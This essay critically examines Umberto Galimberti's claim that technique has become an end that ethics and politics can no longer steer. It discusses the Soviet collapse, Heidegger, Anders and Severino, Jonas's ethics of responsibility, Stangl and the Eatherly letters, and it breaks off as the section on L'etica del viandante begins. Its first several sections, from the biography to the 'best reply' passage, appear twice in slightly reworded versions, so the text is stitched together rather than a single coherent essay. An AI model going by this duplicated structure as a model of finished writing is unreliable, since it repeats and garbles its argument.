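# Umberto Galimberti on why ethics and politics cannot steer technology

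## How technology turned from a means into an end, according to Galimberti

Umberto Galimberti (Monza, 1942) is an Italian philosopher and psychoanalyst best known for arguing that technology has stopped being a tool and has become the environment people live in, and that it now determines which goals they pursue. He therefore concludes that the ethics and politics Europeans inherited can no longer steer it. Both assume that people choose a goal first and then look for the means, which he thinks no longer happens.

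Galimberti studied philosophy in Milan and became a pupil of the German-Swiss psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, whose work he translated into Italian. He taught at the University of Venice and has written for the newspaper *la Repubblica* since 1995. Specialists abroad have paid him less attention than Italian readers have. Lanza and Abrahão point out in *Umberto Galimberti* (2025) that even the 2021 collection *Italian Philosophy of Technology* does not mention him in any of its sixteen chapters.

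Galimberti's main work on the subject is *Psiche e techne* (1999), a very long study of what technology does to the human mind. *L'etica del viandante* (2023) asks what ethics remains possible afterwards. Heos.it's notice of the book sums up its premise as "la tecnica funziona", meaning that technique works and does nothing else. *Le disavventure della verità* (2025) is a short history of the idea of truth from the Greeks and the Hebrew Bible to the present, when, according to Heos.it's notice of that book, truth has become "efficacia" (efficacy).

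### What technique is, and why humans need it

Galimberti's word is *tecnica*, which translators render as technology, technics or technique. He told the Brazilian magazine IHU On-Line (2014) that technique is a kind of rationality that seeks the most results from the least means, whereas machines are technology. His example is the mobile phone, which was once bulky and had one function but is now small and has a thousand. *Man in the Age of Technics*, an English version of the introduction to *Psiche e techne*, defines technique more broadly, as both the whole stock of technical means, or "apparatus", and the reasoning that governs their use by the standards of function and efficiency. The apparatus includes tax offices as well as turbines. People inside it are functionaries, who carry out the actions their posts prescribe.

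In *Man in the Age of Technology*, Galimberti treats technique as part of human life from the beginning. He rejects the old definition of man as a thinking animal because, he argues, humans lack instinct, the fixed response to a stimulus that defines an animal. A grazing animal eats hay and ignores meat without being taught. Humans must work out what to do, so they plan, store food before they are hungry, and make tools. He dates humanity from the moment an anthropoid picked fruit with a stick. He also traces freedom to the lack of instinct, since a creature without fixed responses has to choose.

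The premise that humans have no instincts is false if taken literally, because newborn babies suck without being taught. The introduction to *Psiche e techne* makes the more careful claim that human instincts are too few and too imprecise to live by, which is enough for the argument.

Galimberti traces the origins of technique to a myth in Plato's *Protagoras*. In his retelling, Zeus asks Epimetheus to distribute abilities among living things, but Epimetheus gives them all away before he reaches man, so his brother Prometheus gives man foresight instead. In Plato's longer version, humans who have fire and craft but no political skill wrong one another and begin to perish, until Zeus sends them justice and mutual respect. This ending is awkward for Galimberti's later argument that politics has lost its hold on technique, because in the myth technique alone is not enough to keep humans alive.

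Galimberti's modern authority is Arnold Gehlen, a twentieth-century German philosopher who based his theory of human nature on what humans lack. Castro (2024), in *A idade da técnica*, lists the deficits that Galimberti takes from Gehlen: humans mature slowly outside the womb, their drives have no preset object, and they have no particular natural environment. Because technique compensates for these deficits, Galimberti calls it "the essence of man", which he intends as a biological claim rather than as praise.

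### The argument

Although technique has been there from the start, Galimberti argues that it escaped human control only recently, because its scale changed. In Aeschylus' *Prometheus Bound*, Prometheus admits that technique is far weaker than necessity. For the Greeks this was true, since the soil closed again after the plough opened it. The ancient city was an enclosure within nature, but today, Galimberti writes, the city reaches to the ends of the earth and nature is enclosed within it.

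1. A large enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality. The principle comes from Hegel's *Science of Logic*, and so, according to Galimberti, does the example: a man who plucks out one hair, or two, still has hair, but if he plucks them all he is bald.
2. Marx found such a change in money. Money starts as a means of getting goods and meeting needs. Once every good and every need passes through money, getting money becomes the main end, and people decide what to produce, and whose needs to meet, by whether it brings money in.
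3. Technical means have grown in the same way. When they barely covered human needs, people began with the need and looked for the tool. Now people can reach none of their goals without technical means.
4. Acquiring those means therefore becomes the first end, the one that everybody has to pursue in order to pursue anything else.
5. The order of choice then turns round. People no longer start from a goal and search for the means; the means at hand show them which goals they might have, and every goal they reach serves to increase the means.

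Galimberti writes that technique becomes an end "not because technique proposes something to itself" but because people need it to achieve any purpose. This argument doesn't require machines to have desires. He was less careful in an interview with IHU On-Line, where he said that technique wants itself and its own development. Unless he meant that figuratively, it is a different and much worse theory.

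Castro separates two stages in the argument. In the first (step 4), people need technique to reach any end, but the ends are still their own. In the second (step 5), technique absorbs those ends. A person could accept step 4 and remain an ordinary humanist who depends on technology. Step 5 leads Galimberti to call technique an "absolute", in the Latin sense of released from every bond, and to say that a thing now has value only if it is good for something else.

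Galimberti also disagrees with Marx about alienation. For Marx, the alienated worker has lost himself to a master but could in principle recover himself. Galimberti argues that in the age of technique, masters and servants alike obey the requirements of the apparatus. Because nobody can imagine an alternative, people do not feel estranged and instead identify with their function.

### The Soviet example

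Galimberti's historical evidence is the fall of the Soviet Union, and he takes the reasoning from *Il declino del capitalismo* (1993) by the philosopher Emanuele Severino (1929–2020). In the early 1960s, Galimberti writes, Soviet technique matched American technique. The Soviets had put Sputnik into orbit, and nobody imagined that their state would collapse. By the 1980s they could no longer catch up with the Americans. Mikhail Gorbachev pleaded with Ronald Reagan not to build a shield against nuclear missiles, because the Soviets had nothing to counter it with, and from that point their state "was bound to collapse". In this account, communism was the end and technique the only means to it, so when Soviet technique fell behind, communism collapsed too. Galimberti rejects the usual explanations, poverty and the lack of freedom, because he holds that "humanistic" reasons never cause historical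 collapses.

He gives no evidence for that "never". He also says the Americans still had no satellite in the early 1960s, but they launched one in January 1958. That error matters little to his argument, but other historical cases weaken it more. China in 1989 was technically weaker than the Soviet Union, and its Communist Party is still in power. The Soviet Union survived from 1945 to 1949 without an atomic bomb, while its rival had one. Falling behind may have contributed to the Soviet collapse, but it can't have been enough to cause it.

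Even if he is right about the cause, a state that perishes because it lacks the means to its end is what one would expect if technique were a vital means. The example supports step 4 at most. It does show that, because of their rivalry, neither side was free to decide for itself how much technique was enough.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Something can be necessary for every purpose, and sought by everyone for that reason, and still be only a means. People will drop any other project to get air, yet nobody concludes that they live in order to breathe. So step 4 does not follow from step 3 unless "end" just means "what one must get first", and in that sense the conclusion is harmless. Even if a great increase may produce something new in kind, as Hegel's principle allows, it doesn't follow that the new thing will be an end.

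The word "technique" is also ambiguous. If it covers all reasoning from ends to efficient means, no one reaches a goal without it, but that was already true of the anthropoid with the stick, and nothing has changed since. If it means the modern apparatus, something has changed, but the premise no longer holds for every end, since two friends on a walk need very little of that apparatus.

The money analogy suggests a better argument. People used money for most purchases long before capitalism, and most of them went on treating it as a means. On Marx's account, competition with other capitalists is what forces a capitalist to accumulate without limit. Galimberti could say the same of technique, and a passage by Severino that he quotes in *Psiche e techne*, and that Lanza and Abrahão reproduce, supplies most of the argument. Severino writes that each ideology uses the apparatus as its instrument,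 but that the apparatus already has an objective of its own, "the indefinite increase of power", meaning the capacity to reach any objective. Ideological aims end up subordinate to that capacity. Rivalry would explain why, since a state that lets its ideals slow its technique loses to a state that does not, and the ideals that survive are the ones that don't interfere with technique. Technique might therefore become an end in a way that air never does, because no one has to breathe more than their neighbours.

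I think this is the best reply open to him.

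## How technology turned from a means into an end, according to Galimberti

Umberto Galimberti (Monza, 1942) is an Italian philosopher and psychoanalyst best known for arguing that technology has changed from a tool into the environment people live in, and that it now determines which goals they pursue. He concludes that the ethics and politics Europeans inherited can no longer steer it. Both assume that people first choose a goal and then look for the means, which he thinks is no longer the case.

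Galimberti studied philosophy in Milan and became a pupil of the German-Swiss psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, whose work he translated into Italian. He taught at the University of Venice and has written for the newspaper *la Repubblica* since 1995. Academic philosophers of technology have paid him less attention than the Italian public has. Lanza and Abrahão point out in *Umberto Galimberti* (2025) that none of the sixteen chapters of *Italian Philosophy of Technology*, a 2021 collection, mentions him.

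Galimberti's main work on the subject is *Psiche e techne* (1999), a very long study of what technology does to the human mind. *L'etica del viandante* (2023) is about what ethics remains possible afterwards. Heos.it's notice of the book gives its premise as "la tecnica funziona" (technology works), and does nothing else. *Le disavventure della verità* (2025) is a short history of the idea of truth from the Greeks and the Hebrew Bible to the present, when, according to Heos.it's notice of that book, truth has become efficacy.

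### What technique is, and why humans need it

Galimberti's word is *tecnica*, which translators render as technology, technics or technique. He told the Brazilian magazine IHU On-Line (2014) that machines are technology, whereas technique is a kind of rationality that seeks the most results from the least means. His example is the mobile phone, which was once bulky with one function and is now small with a thousand. *Man in the Age of Technics*, an English version of the introduction to *Psiche e techne*, defines technique more broadly. There it covers both the technical means, which together make up the "apparatus", and the reasoning that governs their use by the standards of function and efficiency. The apparatus includes tax offices as well as turbines. A person inside it is a functionary, who carries out the actions that the post prescribes.

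In *Man in the Age of Technology*, Galimberti argues that technique is as old as humanity, which he dates from the moment an anthropoid picked fruit with a stick. He rejects the old definition of man as a thinking animal because humans lack instinct, the fixed response to a stimulus that defines an animal. A grazing animal eats hay and ignores meat without being taught. Humans must work out what to do, so they plan, look for food before they are hungry, and make tools. He also traces freedom to this lack of instinct, since a creature without fixed responses has to choose.

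The premise that humans have no instincts is false if taken literally, because newborn babies suck without being taught. The introduction to *Psiche e techne* makes the more careful claim that human instincts are too few and too imprecise to live by, which is enough for Galimberti's argument.

Galimberti traces the origin of technique to a myth in Plato's *Protagoras*. In his retelling, Zeus asks Epimetheus to distribute abilities among living things. Epimetheus gives them all away before he reaches man, so his brother Prometheus gives man foresight instead. In Plato's version, the story continues. Humans have fire and craft but no political skill, so they wrong one another and begin to perish, until Zeus sends them justice and mutual respect. This ending is awkward for Galimberti's argument that politics has lost its hold on technique, because in the myth technique alone does not keep people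 alive.

Galimberti's modern authority is Arnold Gehlen, a twentieth-century German philosopher who based his theory of human nature on what humans lack. Castro (2024), in *A idade da técnica*, lists the deficits that Galimberti takes from Gehlen: humans mature slowly outside the womb, their drives have no preset object, and they have no particular natural environment. Because technique compensates for these deficits, Galimberti calls it "the essence of man", which he means as a biological claim and not as praise.

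### The argument

According to Galimberti, technique has been there from the start but has only recently escaped its makers' control, because its scale has changed. In Aeschylus' *Prometheus Bound*, Prometheus himself admits that technique is far weaker than necessity. This was true for the Greeks, since the soil closed again after the plough opened it. The ancient city was an enclosure inside nature, but Galimberti writes that the city now reaches to the ends of the earth and nature has become the enclosure.

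1. A large enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality. The principle comes from Hegel's *Science of Logic*, and so, according to Galimberti, does the example: a man who plucks out one hair, or two, still has hair, but if he plucks them all he is bald.
2. Marx found such a change in money. Money starts as a means of getting goods and meeting needs. Once every good and every need passes through money, getting money becomes the main end, and people decide what to produce, and which needs to meet, with that end in view.
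3. Technical means have grown in the same way. When they barely covered human needs, people began with the need and looked for the tool. Now people can reach none of their goals without technical means.
4. Acquiring those means therefore becomes the first end, the one that everybody has to pursue in order to pursue anything else.
5. The order of choice then turns round. The means at hand show people which goals they might have, and every goal they reach serves to increase the means.

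Galimberti writes that technique becomes an end "not because technique proposes something to itself" but because people must use it to pursue any purpose. This argument doesn't require machines to have desires. He was less careful in the interview with IHU On-Line, where he said that technique wants itself and its own development. He may have meant this figuratively, but if he didn't, it is a different and much worse theory.

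Castro separates two stages in the argument. In the first, technique is the universal intermediary, but people still have ends of their own. In the second, it absorbs those ends. A person could accept step 4 and remain an ordinary humanist who relies on a lot of equipment. Step 5 leads Galimberti to call technique an "absolute", in the Latin sense of being free of every bond, and to say that a thing now has value only if it is good for something else.

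Galimberti also disagrees with Marx about alienation. For Marx, the alienated worker has lost himself to a master and could in principle get himself back. Galimberti argues that in the age of technique, masters and servants alike obey the requirements of the apparatus, and nobody can imagine an alternative to feel estranged from. People identify with their function instead.

### The Soviet example

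Galimberti's historical evidence is the fall of the Soviet Union, and his reasoning comes from *Il declino del capitalismo* (1993) by Emanuele Severino (1929–2020), a philosopher from Brescia. Galimberti writes that in the early 1960s, Soviet technique matched American technique. The Soviets had put Sputnik into orbit, and a collapse was out of the question. By the 1980s the Americans were too far ahead to catch. Mikhail Gorbachev pleaded with Ronald Reagan not to build a shield against nuclear missiles, because the Soviets could not counter it, and from that point their state "was bound to collapse". In this account, communism was the end and technique the only means to it, so when Soviet technique fell behind, communism collapsed too. Galimberti dismisses the usual explanations, poverty and the lack of freedom, because he holds that "humanistic" reasons never cause historical collapses.

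He gives no evidence for that "never". He also says the Americans still had no satellite in the early 1960s, when they had launched one in January 1958, but this error barely affects his argument. Counterexamples are a bigger problem. China in 1989 was technically weaker than the Soviet Union, and its Communist Party is still in power. The Soviet Union itself survived from 1945 to 1949 without an atomic bomb while the United States had one. Falling behind may have contributed to the Soviet collapse, but it can't have been enough to cause it.

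Even if he is right about the cause, a state perishing because it lacked the means to its end is what we would expect if technique were a vital means. The example supports step 4 at most, but it does show that rivalry kept both sides from deciding for themselves how much technique was enough.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Something can be necessary for every purpose, and sought by everyone for that reason, and still be only a means. People will drop any other project to get air, for example, but nobody concludes that they live in order to breathe. So step 4 does not follow from step 3, unless "end" just means "what one must get first", in which case the conclusion is harmless. Hegel's principle doesn't help either, because it allows that a great increase may produce something new in kind but leaves open what the new thing will be.

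The word "technique" is also ambiguous. If it covers all reasoning from ends to efficient means, no one reaches a goal without it, but that was already true of the anthropoid with the stick. Something has changed if the word means the modern apparatus, but then the premise doesn't hold for every end, since two friends on a walk need very little of that apparatus.

The money analogy points to a better argument. People used money long before capitalism, and most of them went on treating it as a means. On Marx's account, competition with other capitalists forces a capitalist to accumulate without limit. Galimberti could say the same of technique, and a passage by Severino that he quotes in *Psiche e techne*, reproduced by Lanza and Abrahão, supplies most of the argument. Severino writes that each ideology uses the apparatus as its instrument, but the apparatus already has an objective of its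 own, "the indefinite increase of power", meaning the capacity to reach any objective. Ideological aims end up subordinate to that capacity. Rivalry explains why, since a state that lets its ideals slow its technique loses to a state that does not, and the ideals that survive are those compatible with more technique. Technique might therefore become an end in this sense, whereas air never does, because no one has to breathe more than a rival.

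This is the best reply open to him, but it turns what looked like a deduction into a claim about history. The claim is true only where people do sacrifice their goals to capacity, and it is open to the objection that rivals sometimes agree on a limit. As his one example, Galimberti writes that the nuclear powers can already destroy the planet 10,000 times over and still pay for research to perfect the bomb. The figure is rhetorical, and a government afraid of its rival does have a purpose, security, even if the research serves that purpose badly.

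In the same essay, Galimberti admits that economics still controls science, because investors fund only research that promises a quick return, though he says techno-science will break free "very soon". Yet in *Psiche e techne* he says the age of technique begins when the universe of means has no end in view, not even profit. By that definition the age has not begun, although he elsewhere dates it from the Second World War.

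### What he owes to Heidegger, Anders and Severino

Galimberti takes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whom he also translated, the idea that technique is a way of seeing before it is a set of devices. People look at a forest and see furniture, or at a river and see electricity. He also takes from Heidegger the worry that opens *Psiche e techne*, that a wholly technical world is less disturbing than how unprepared people are for it. But Heidegger held that technique only brings out possibilities already there, while Galimberti thinks it can make the impossible possible. He also dismisses Heidegger's late remark that only a god can save us, because technique, as Lanza and Abrahão quote him, grew out of the corrosion of God's throne. Castro objects that Galimberti's criticism of Heidegger ends by giving in to a naturalistic model. The objection has some force, since an account that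 starts from missing instincts explains technique biologically.

Galimberti takes much of the psychology in his account from Günther Anders, a pupil of Heidegger's who fled the Nazis to America. *La tecnica e il destino dell'uomo*, an article on Anders and Severino, explains Anders's phrase "Promethean shame" as the inadequacy that makers feel before products that outperform them. Galimberti also follows Anders in treating Nazism as the rehearsal for the age of technique, when people stopped acting for ends they were responsible for and merely did their jobs. A clear break between the two thinkers is hard to find, and they differ more in their projects. Anders, whom Astone (2015) reads as pessimistic and catastrophic overall, writes about the time of the end, while Galimberti wants to rebuild psychology on human action instead of the soul or the subject.

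Galimberti owes the most to Severino, including the argument that technology turned from a means into an end. Severino also held that the West is fundamentally nihilistic because it treats things as what human power can bring out of nothing and return to nothing. He found this view already in Plato. Galimberti places the decisive break later, in the biblical ideas that the world was created from nothing and given to Adam to rule. He can therefore still use the Greeks, who saw nature as unchangeable, as a standard for judging what went wrong.

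### Is he a technological pessimist?

Lanza and Abrahão conclude that *Psiche e techne* is not fatalistic because they find in it three human capacities that could counter the rule of technique: adaptation, anticipation and imagination. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. One passage they cite on adaptation describes people who fit into the apparatus without effort, which sounds more like part of the problem than a way to counter it. As for anticipation, Galimberti writes in the introduction that technique, born under the sign of Prometheus the foreseer, ends by taking foresight away.

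Galimberti is even more pessimistic in his public remarks. When IHU On-Line asked him whether Western societies had reached a dead end, he said yes, and that it was useless to hope. At the end of the interview, he added that he was glad to be too old to see the end of humanism. Giornale di Brescia's *Galimberti e la metamorfosi della verità* (2026), a report on a talk he gave in Brescia in August 2026, says he is not an optimist.

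Galimberti is a technopessimist about our ability to control technology, but he would not rather be without it. He thinks there would have been no humans without technique, and he finds complaints about the present age slightly pathetic, given the comfort and freedom it has brought. In *Psiche e techne*, his "fragile hope" is that people might come to understand what is happening to them. He says this would not be enough to master technique, only to keep it from happening without their knowledge.

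## Why he thinks ethics and politics have lost their hold

Galimberti hopes only that people will understand technique, because he thinks they have no means left to control it. If technique now sets the goals, morality and government have lost that role. He thinks none of the moral theories Europeans inherited can deal with technique. Even a better theory would reach few people, because most no longer see themselves as responsible for their work.

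### Three moralities

In *Man in the Age of Technology*, Galimberti writes that the West has known basically three kinds of morality. The oldest is Christian morality, which judges people by their intentions. He says European law grew out of it, which is why courts ask whether a killer meant to kill. He thinks intentions hardly matter when the result could be devastating. He judges the atomic bomb by how much it can destroy, not by why the physicist Enrico Fermi "and his friends" decided to work on it.

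He is right that the damage is the same whatever the physicists were thinking. But their reasons affected what they did. Many joined because they feared a German bomb, and one, Joseph Rotblat, left in late 1944 when he learned that Germany was not going to have one. Christian moralists also consider consequences. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, forbids causing a foreseen harm out of proportion to the intended good, and modern law sometimes makes people liable for harm they never intended.

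The second morality is Kant's, which Galimberti sums up as "man is an end, not a means". His first complaint is that nobody has ever put it into practice. An immigrant's existence and basic needs do not justify his presence in Italy, for example, but a job does. His second is that if only human beings are ends, everything else is a means, including air, water, animals and plants. Neither Christians nor Kantians took responsibility for nature, he says, because they had no need to while people were few and nature was lush. As a result, everyone feels that rape is immoral, but hardly anyone feels the same about pollution, even where it is illegal.

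The first complaint shows that people ignore Kant, not that he is wrong. Kant also allows us to treat people as means, as long as we don't treat them *merely* as means. A country may therefore value an immigrant's work if that is not all it values about the immigrant.

The second complaint is better. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who, like Anders, studied under Heidegger, had already made it. His *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) argued that earlier ethics dealt with how human beings treat one another and that modern technology requires something new. Even so, a Kantian can justify much of the protection nature needs. People breathe the air, so whoever poisons it wrongs them. The Kantian has difficulty only with cases like a species of beetle that no human being will ever need or miss.

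The third morality is the ethics of responsibility, which judges conduct by its foreseeable consequences. Galimberti dates it to 1910, although the sociologist Max Weber set it out in a lecture of 1919. Galimberti objects that the consequences of research cannot be foreseen. One scientist studies a molecule for twenty years, another studies a different molecule for fifteen, and combining their results may produce something useful that neither was aiming at. In *Man in the Age of Technics*, he adds that this is a new kind of ignorance. People in the past could not foresee results because they knew too little, whereas people now cannot because of "an excess of our power to do", which has far outgrown the power to foresee.

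This objection works well for basic research, but not for most of his own examples. A bomb does what its makers built it to do, so we can judge them for it by Weber's ethics. A hard case is a product that passes every test but turns out to be harmful after thirty years of use.

### Jonas's answer

Jonas designed his ethics for such cases. Galimberti treats *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which Jonas published in German in 1979, as a revival of Weber, and he rejects both men with one argument that quotes only Weber. This is unfair to Jonas, who was just as worried about unforeseen results. As Berdinesen (2023) explains in an article also called *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a basic thesis of the book is that the golden promises of modern technology have turned into a threat. Jonas thought people have a duty to seek more knowledge. But according to Bertrand's *The Roots of Hans Jonas'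 Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019), he also saw that they would never resolve the uncertainty, so he needed a rule for acting despite it.

Jonas's rule is that when forecasts differ, people should "give ear to those that warn catastrophe". Suppose nine experts expect a new technology to be useful, and a tenth thinks it might destroy the conditions for human life. Someone who weighs consequences by their likelihood would probably go ahead. Jonas would side with the tenth expert even if she is probably wrong, because the first duty is to keep genuine human life possible, and no benefit could make up for losing it. Bertrand points out that this rule, which requires only that the catastrophe be possible, is stricter than the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves.

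If people follow the rule, many of the disasters they guard against will never happen, and those who warned of them will look foolish. Jonas thought mocking them would be unjust. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*.

This answers Galimberti's objection as he states it. He says responsibility fails because nobody can foresee what will happen, but Jonas only asks people to consider what might. The rule doesn't help with a harm nobody has imagined, because then there is no warning to heed. It also doesn't help when warnings conflict, as when one person fears a reactor accident and another fears the warming from the coal that would replace the reactor.

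Someone also has to apply the rule. Bertrand writes that it is still an open question how a democracy could do so, and Jonas himself wondered whether an autocracy would manage it better. Galimberti's argument is stronger here. In *Man in the Age of Technics*, he asks how anyone can stop people who are able to do something from doing it. A better moral rule won't stop them unless they still think moral rules apply to their work.

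### Acting and doing

Galimberti thinks ethics and politics have mostly lost their hold on technology, and he explains why with a distinction he takes from Anders. People act (*agire*) when they pursue an end. They merely do (*fare*) when they carry out a task well regardless of its end, either because they don't know the end or because they aren't responsible for it. Galimberti considers the people in a landmine factory workers rather than criminals, since they would happily move to a food company for double the pay. He also thinks it obvious that the employees of an Italian bank were not guilty when the bank was caught up in an arms scandal involving Saddam Hussein. He remarks that in a technological society, the Nuremberg defendants' reply that they had only followed orders could seem perfectly correct.

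His definition groups together two very different people. A bank clerk who has never heard of the arms deal cannot be held responsible for it. But the landmine worker knows what the mines are for, and he is free to leave, since he would do so for better pay. His indifference to the end doesn't remove his responsibility for it. The judges at Nuremberg saw this difference and rejected the defence. Galimberti may well be right about how people at work feel, but that doesn't show the feeling is justified.

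Galimberti makes a stronger argument in *Man in the Age of Technics*, which is that the effects of many people's work add up until nobody can trace the result to what any of them intended. That could happen even if all of them were conscientious. But his two main examples are about individuals who knew what they had taken part in.

The first is Franz Stangl, the commandant of the Treblinka death camp, whom the journalist Gitta Sereny interviewed in prison in 1971. In Galimberti's retelling, Sereny asked only how he could have killed 5,000 people a day and what he felt. Stangl did not seem to understand the question. He kept repeating that 3,000 people arrived at eleven in the morning and had to be dead by three, because another 2,000 were coming. The system worked, and "because it worked, it was irreversible".

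Stangl did make the last remark, when Sereny asked whether he could not have stopped the whips and the nakedness. But he understood her questions well. In the extract in Facing History's *A Commandant's View*, he says it was months before he could look one of the prisoners in the eye. He took a large glass of brandy to bed every night. He had gardens, kitchens and new barracks built to take his mind off the killing, and when thoughts came, he made himself "concentrate on work, work, and again work". He came to think of the victims as cargo. Years later, in Brazil, he saw cattle in slaughterhouse pens, was reminded of Poland, and could no longer eat tinned meat.

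Stangl was awaiting the result of his appeal, so he had reason to present himself as trapped in a system. Even so, he described a long effort not to think about an end he knew perfectly well. His work made that effort easier, and to that extent his account supports Galimberti. But he also needed brandy, which he would not have needed if the apparatus had really turned him into someone who merely did his job.

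### The pilot who wrote back

The second example is the pilot who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Galimberti writes that Anders sent the pilot a sixty-page letter asking where he had found the strength to do it. The pilot never replied, but later told a magazine that he would have answered, "Nothing, it was my job."

Almost none of this is true. Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, who had flown ahead to check the weather and signalled the bomber to go on, but had not dropped the bomb himself. The letter, dated 3 June 1959, takes up about five pages in print, and Eatherly answered it on 12 June. Their published correspondence, *Burning Conscience* (1962), contains more than fifty letters. In his first reply, Eatherly said nearly the opposite of "it was my job". He wrote that people would have to re-examine their "willingness to surrender responsibility for our thoughts and actions to some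 social institution".

Galimberti may have mixed up two letters. Anders also wrote an open letter, long enough to publish as a small book, to Adolf Eichmann's eldest son, who did not answer. Rasini, an Italian scholar who discusses that letter, says the idea behind it is that a totalitarian system makes people part of a machine in which feelings and responsibility no longer play any role. The pilot's supposed answer sounds more like Paul Tibbets, who flew the bomber and never expressed regret.

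The mistake matters because Anders used Eatherly to argue against the excuse that Galimberti thinks technique has made respectable. In January 1961 Anders wrote to President Kennedy about the case and compared Eatherly with Eichmann, who was then calling himself a little cog in the machinery. Anders called Eatherly Eichmann's "antipode" because Eatherly saw the machinery as a danger to conscience, not as an excuse for having none. Anders held that morally there is no such thing as merely "co-acting", and that people do whatever they help to do. Galimberti took the distinction between acting and doing from Anders, but Anders did not think that doing frees anyone from responsibility.

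Eatherly's story also needs some caution. He had been in and out of a military hospital for years and had committed a string of odd crimes, including hold-ups in which he took nothing. Anders thought Eatherly was seeking the punishment that the world had refused him. A reviewer in The Spectator (1962) accepted that the letters showed a man overwhelmed by horror, but suspected the book was helping to manufacture a myth.

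Other men involved fit Galimberti's description better. In his first letter, Anders quotes Joe Stiborik, the radar operator on the bomber, who said that "for me it was just a bigger bomb". Even on Anders's account, Eatherly learned about the atomic project only afterwards, so he felt responsible too late to stop anything. His case is good evidence that people can recover a sense of responsibility after working as part of a machine, but not that they will recover it in time to prevent harm.

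### Politics, economics and technique

Galimberti's political argument starts from Plato, who thought that experts in a craft know how to do things but not whether or why to do them. Plato therefore held that another craft has to direct the rest, and he called it the royal art, or the art of government. In his *Statesman*, a general knows how to win a war, but the statesman decides whether to fight one.

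Galimberti argues that this order has now reversed. Politicians must look to the economy before deciding anything, and investors must look at the technical resources available. When Italians say that the only way to survive Chinese competition is to invest in research, they admit that technology ranks above economics and economics above politics. He borrows the philosopher Giacomo Marramao's comparison of politics to a deposed ruler, useful only for ceremonies and for stirring up feelings of belonging. In *Man in the Age of Technics*, Galimberti says politicians make real decisions only where technique still has gaps.

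Politicians can need technique without being controlled by it, just as a general needs supplies but the quartermaster does not choose the war. The Chinese example is more persuasive, because a country with strong competitors may have little choice about whether to keep up, as with the Soviet Union in the arms race. But in that case competition is limiting the politicians' choices, and technique is their means of competing.

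Galimberti also thinks that power no longer has the shape of a triangle, with those who give orders at the top and those who obey or disobey at the bottom. A technical system depends on all its parts working together, so anyone inside it can bring it to a halt. Galimberti says that ten radar controllers are enough to stop all air traffic, whereas a traditional strike needs 80 or 90 per cent of the workers. He concludes that a politician now has to be a skilled broker, and that the decisive leader, a type Italians admired in the 1980s when Bettino Craxi was prime minister, is the least effective kind.

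Air traffic control is a poor example for Galimberti's argument. In August 1981 about 13,000 American controllers went on strike. Ronald Reagan gave them two days to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 of them, while supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept a reduced service going. The controllers had real power, since rebuilding the workforce took years, but a decisive politician still defeated them.

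The example also fits badly with what Galimberti says about doing. If ten people can stop a system by refusing to work, the functionaries of the apparatus are far from helpless, and whether they think about the purpose of their work matters a great deal. Anders drew this conclusion when he praised Eatherly's "courageous refusal" to go along with the stockpiling of atomic weapons, whereas Galimberti sees only that such people make a country harder to govern.

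### Voters and experts

Finally, Galimberti worries that technology could end democracy, because it forces people to vote on things they don't understand. His examples are the Italian referendum on artificial insemination and the debates over nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He says only a doctor, a nuclear physicist or a geneticist can give a qualified opinion on these. Everyone else goes by party loyalty, fondness for some politician, or whoever was most persuasive on television. Galimberti calls this "telecracy" and compares it to the rhetoric that Plato attacked in at least ten dialogues.

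Plato is an odd ally for someone worried about democracy, since he ranked it just above tyranny. His distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing whether to do it also undermines Galimberti's argument. Galimberti relies on this distinction to explain why politics should direct technique, but he doesn't apply it to voters. A nuclear physicist knows how a power station works but has no special knowledge of whether to build one. Similarly, a medical degree doesn't settle the questions in the 2005 referendum on artificial insemination, which included whether couples could use donors and whether the law should protect the embryo's rights alongside those of the parents.

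Anders was much more consistent about this. In the "Commandments in the Atomic Age" that he sent to Eatherly, he attacked the belief that every problem belongs to some group of specialists. He argued that people who are not permitted to meddle with a problem soon feel that they don't need to, and so they stop being afraid of the bomb. He thought politicians and generals were no more competent than anyone else to decide about the end of the world.

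Eatherly's case shows what can happen when laypeople defer too much to experts. In January 1961 a jury in Waco, Texas, found him insane. Ray Bell, a local reporter who spoke to all six jurors afterwards, wrote in a letter printed by Eatherly and Anders that the jury had followed the psychiatrists blindly. Bell also mentions the claim that shaking a man's hand could reveal his mental condition. Bell was on Eatherly's side, so his account is hardly neutral, but if it is accurate, the jurors should have trusted their own judgment a little more.

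Galimberti still has a point, because facts and values don't separate neatly. Whether a nuclear power station is worth the risk depends partly on how large the risk is, and most voters can't work that out for themselves. But experts also struggle to understand work outside their own specialty. Galimberti notes that there are American magazines that explain to physicists what other physicists are working on. He concludes that nobody outside science knows enough to control it, but this also means that no scientist knows enough to take the voters' place.

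### Who pays for the research

Galimberti's one large concession is that investors still control research. If scientists were free to aim at what is useful to humanity, he says, malaria and AIDS in Africa would have been overcome long ago. Investors, whose end is profit, still decide which means get developed. This is in tension with his claim in the same essay that the sole aim of techno-science is to increase its own power.

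Galimberti expects techno-science to break free of economics soon because he thinks it is more rational. In his view, economics was once the highest form of rationality, but it is still shaped by a human passion, the love of money, which is irrational by the standard of pure efficiency. Techno-science has no such passion. But researchers would still need funding, and Galimberti doesn't say where they would get it if not from investors.

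## The ethics of the wanderer

If ethics can no longer direct technique, it needs another role, and Galimberti proposes one in *L'etica del viandante*. The first four parts of the book cover the history and the diagnosis, and the fifth, more than 120 pages long, sets out the new ethics. Siliquini-Cinelli, who teaches law at Cardiff, writes in *Katà Métron* (2025) that people who know Galimberti's earlier work will recognise all the arguments. The name is also older than the book. Libreria Coletti's *Il viandante della filosofia*, a bookseller's page on a 2011 volume of conversations with Galimberti, lists a chapter on the "etica del viandante".

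### Duty comes afterwards

A duty normally comes before the deed and determines whether people should do it. Galimberti (2023), in an extract from the book that *La Stampa* printed that September, says that ethics worked this way from Plato until the age of technique. He writes that ethics now follows technique and has to deal with the effects of what people have already done, so we must face its "prescriptive impotence".

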